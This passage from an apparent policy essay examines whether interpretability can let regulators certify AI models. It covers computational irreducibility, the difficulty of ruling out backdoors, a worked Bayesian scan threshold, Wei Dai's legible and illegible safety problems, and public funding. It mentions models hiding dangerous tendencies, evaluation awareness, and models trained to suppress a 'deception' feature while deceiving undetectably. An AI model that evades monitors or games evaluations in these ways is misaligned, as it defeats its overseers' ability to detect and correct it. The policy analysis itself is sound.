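1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = (1,000 × 1,001) ÷ 2 = 500,500

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out the steps. If large neural networks work like this, someone who knew every weight might still be unable to predict a model's answer without running it. Wolfram suspects that forcing networks to be understandable would prevent them from using the processes that make them successful. Hyperdimensional infers that, if he is right, more interpretable models will be less powerful.

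Ball wrote this when researchers had just used sparse autoencoders to find tens of millions of features in Claude and GPT-4, which he admitted was better than he had expected. Researchers have since traced the steps a model takes to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", and changed a model's answer by replacing "spider" with "ant" inside it. These methods are partial shortcuts because they let a person predict how an intervention will change the answer. But the tracing worked well on only a minority of prompts, so Ball may still be right that much of a model will be hard to explain.

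Officials may still know enough to decide. Nobody can follow every molecule in a steam boiler, but an inspector can read the pressure gauge and shut the boiler down. There is a shortcut for predicting the molecules' average effect on the gauge, even if there is none for predicting their paths. Ball allows that models may turn out to be "interpretable enough" for regulators, auditors and lawyers, and he expects engineers to make them fairly or even very predictable. He objects to a rule that requires a perfect explanation, and neither American nor European law on refused applicants contains such a rule.

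Irreducibility also matters little to an official who wants to know about one application, because she can run the model on it. It matters a great deal if she wants to know whether any prompt at all would make the model help to build a weapon. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of only ten tokens is

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

No agency could try every possible prompt. To show that none of them would get a dangerous answer, it would need the kind of shortcut that Ball doubts exists.

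### Showing that something is absent

Interpretability researchers Orgad and colleagues doubt that black-box tests alone can rule out backdoors, and they argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. But they also describe verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanism as "largely unsolved", even when its weights are public. The European Commission could therefore obtain all of a model's weights and still be unable to certify that the model has no dangerous mechanism.

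Researchers can show that a mechanism exists with one good experiment, such as replacing the Texas pattern with California's and getting "Sacramento", but to rule one out they have to know that they have looked everywhere. If Amodei is right that even a small model contains a billion concepts, the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most about 3% of the total.

The missing features are probably skewed toward rare ones, because tools find common features more easily. A tendency that appears only in rare circumstances would leave few traces in the text researchers use to look for it. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, who pioneered this research, as suggesting that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to resolve, which he calls a kind of "dark matter". A dangerous behaviour might also arise from a combination of harmless features and have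 no feature of its own.

A government can require that there be no backdoors without establishing that there are none. Under China's standard for AI services, for example, assessors check for backdoors by reading the provider's inspection records.

A regulator does not always need proof, however. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and would approve its release if the chance were below 1%. A scan wrongly flags 10% of safe models and misses a share *m* of dangerous ones. If the scan finds nothing, the remaining chance of danger is

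0.05*m* ÷ (0.05*m* + 0.95 × 0.90)

This falls to 1% when *m* is about 0.17. A scan that caught a little over 83% of dangerous models would be good enough for her decision, although it would be far from proof.

Nobody can yet show that a scan reaches 83%. To measure it, researchers would need models whose dangerous tendencies they already knew about. They could plant the tendencies, as in AuditBench, but the result might not carry over to tendencies that arise naturally. The regulator's starting estimate of 5% is also a guess. If she started from 20%, a clean scan of the same quality would lower her estimate only to about 4.6%, and she would have to refuse.

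Orgad and colleagues propose a more practical standard for success. They think interpretability helps policy when it gives officials a less disruptive option than a blunt measure such as pausing a model's deployment. The nineteen-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 was one such measure. If Anthropic could have shown that it had removed one dangerous skill and left the rest of the model unchanged, officials might have restored access sooner, though they would first have had to tell Anthropic which skill worried them.

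### Dangers that leaders can and cannot see

A government that acts on what it can observe may neglect everything else. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, extends this worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), which applies "legible" to safety problems instead of models. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a model's deployment until someone solves it. It is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so that they might allow deployment anyway.

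Dai concludes that solving a legible problem can do harm. Suppose leaders will release a very powerful system once the legible problems are solved. Solving those will take four years, and solving the illegible ones will take six. The system will then be in use for two years with the illegible problems unsolved. If researchers work harder and solve the legible problems in three years, this dangerous period grows to three years. But making an illegible problem legible can delay the release until someone solves it. Dai therefore thinks that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

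Dai admits that he has turned a spectrum into two categories. Legibility also depends on who is looking. His follow-up post, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, lists researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers, their advisers and the general public as separate audiences. Evaluation awareness is well known to the people who test Claude, but an official who only counted how often a model mentioned tests could easily miss it.

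Each audience may also need a different explanation. According to Orgad and colleagues, developers can use an analysis of individual training examples, while a doctor needs an explanation in terms of medical features and a policymaker needs a summary of the whole system. A technical paper can make a problem legible to one of these groups but not to the others.

Dai's argument assumes that leaders wait to release a model until they have solved the problems they can see. One reader of his post doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders ignore visible problems, solving those problems does not bring the release forward, and Dai's objection to working on them fails. But making hidden problems visible would then achieve little too.

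In 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after they learned that its agents were using a message board. In June of that year, however, the American government stopped one model and restricted another. So leaders do sometimes stop a model, but only for a few weeks and seemingly for something as easy to understand as skill at cyberattacks.

Dai also gives a counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Researchers may first have to work on more obvious problems to acquire the knowledge they need for some obscure ones. Another reader added that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a partly legible problem helps others see it. This seems true of evaluation awareness. Anthropic began by trying to make its tests more trustworthy, and the results gave outsiders reason to doubt the tests.

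Another reader of Dai's post raised the more troubling objection that people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse. His main example was the common practice of training models on human ratings of their answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 may be another example, since it stopped refusing sensitive questions about China but gave more slanted answers. Training a model on its monitor's flags could have a similar effect.

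Interpretability does not automatically protect against this. If a law penalised companies whenever a "deception" feature became active, they could train their models to keep that feature inactive. A model might then deceive people in ways the tool could not detect. Regulators could reduce the risk by keeping some of their tools secret from developers and by checking the results against how models behave in use.

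### Who pays for better tools

Governments can fund interpretability research now, in case officials need better tools later, without making current rules depend on it. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues for such funding on grounds of national advantage. A military that understood its models could use them with more confidence. The memo cites a 2021 commission on AI and national security, which warned that leaders would not adopt systems that behaved unpredictably and Congress would not fund them.

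The memo recommends funding interpretability through the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The government could use grants, prizes, tax credits or advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not yet exist). It could also sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability researchers to look for flaws in systems meant for high-stakes work and try to repair them. Agencies could prefer interpretable models when they buy AI by counting a lack of understanding as part of a model's cost.

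The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA. However, federal purchasing rules do not require agencies to request an account of a model's internals from vendors. Britain's AISI already does some of this research with public money.

Companies have their own reasons to pay for interpretability research, so the case for subsidizing it is not obvious. Anthropic intends to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers need decisions explained, and Amodei has urged competitors to invest too. But a developer gains less from a tool that lets outsiders catch its mistakes. Public money would probably add the most by paying for independent replications, measurements of how often tools fail, and methods that work on several companies' models.

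Some of the proposed spending also depends on a measure that does not yet exist. A government cannot promise to buy a reliable deception detector until it has defined "reliable", and the Federation of American Scientists memo concedes that ranking companies or models by interpretability is difficult at present. An agency that applied the purchasing preference too early might pay extra for a model because its vendor's diagrams were convincing, even if the model was no more interpretable than others. The memo suggests the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, could develop the metrics, although it says this too may be premature.

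Amodei also argues that controls on chip exports to China could give the United States a lead of one or two years, and that it could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before it builds the most powerful systems. This would require the American government to slow its own companies while they were ahead, when they had the most to gain from continuing.
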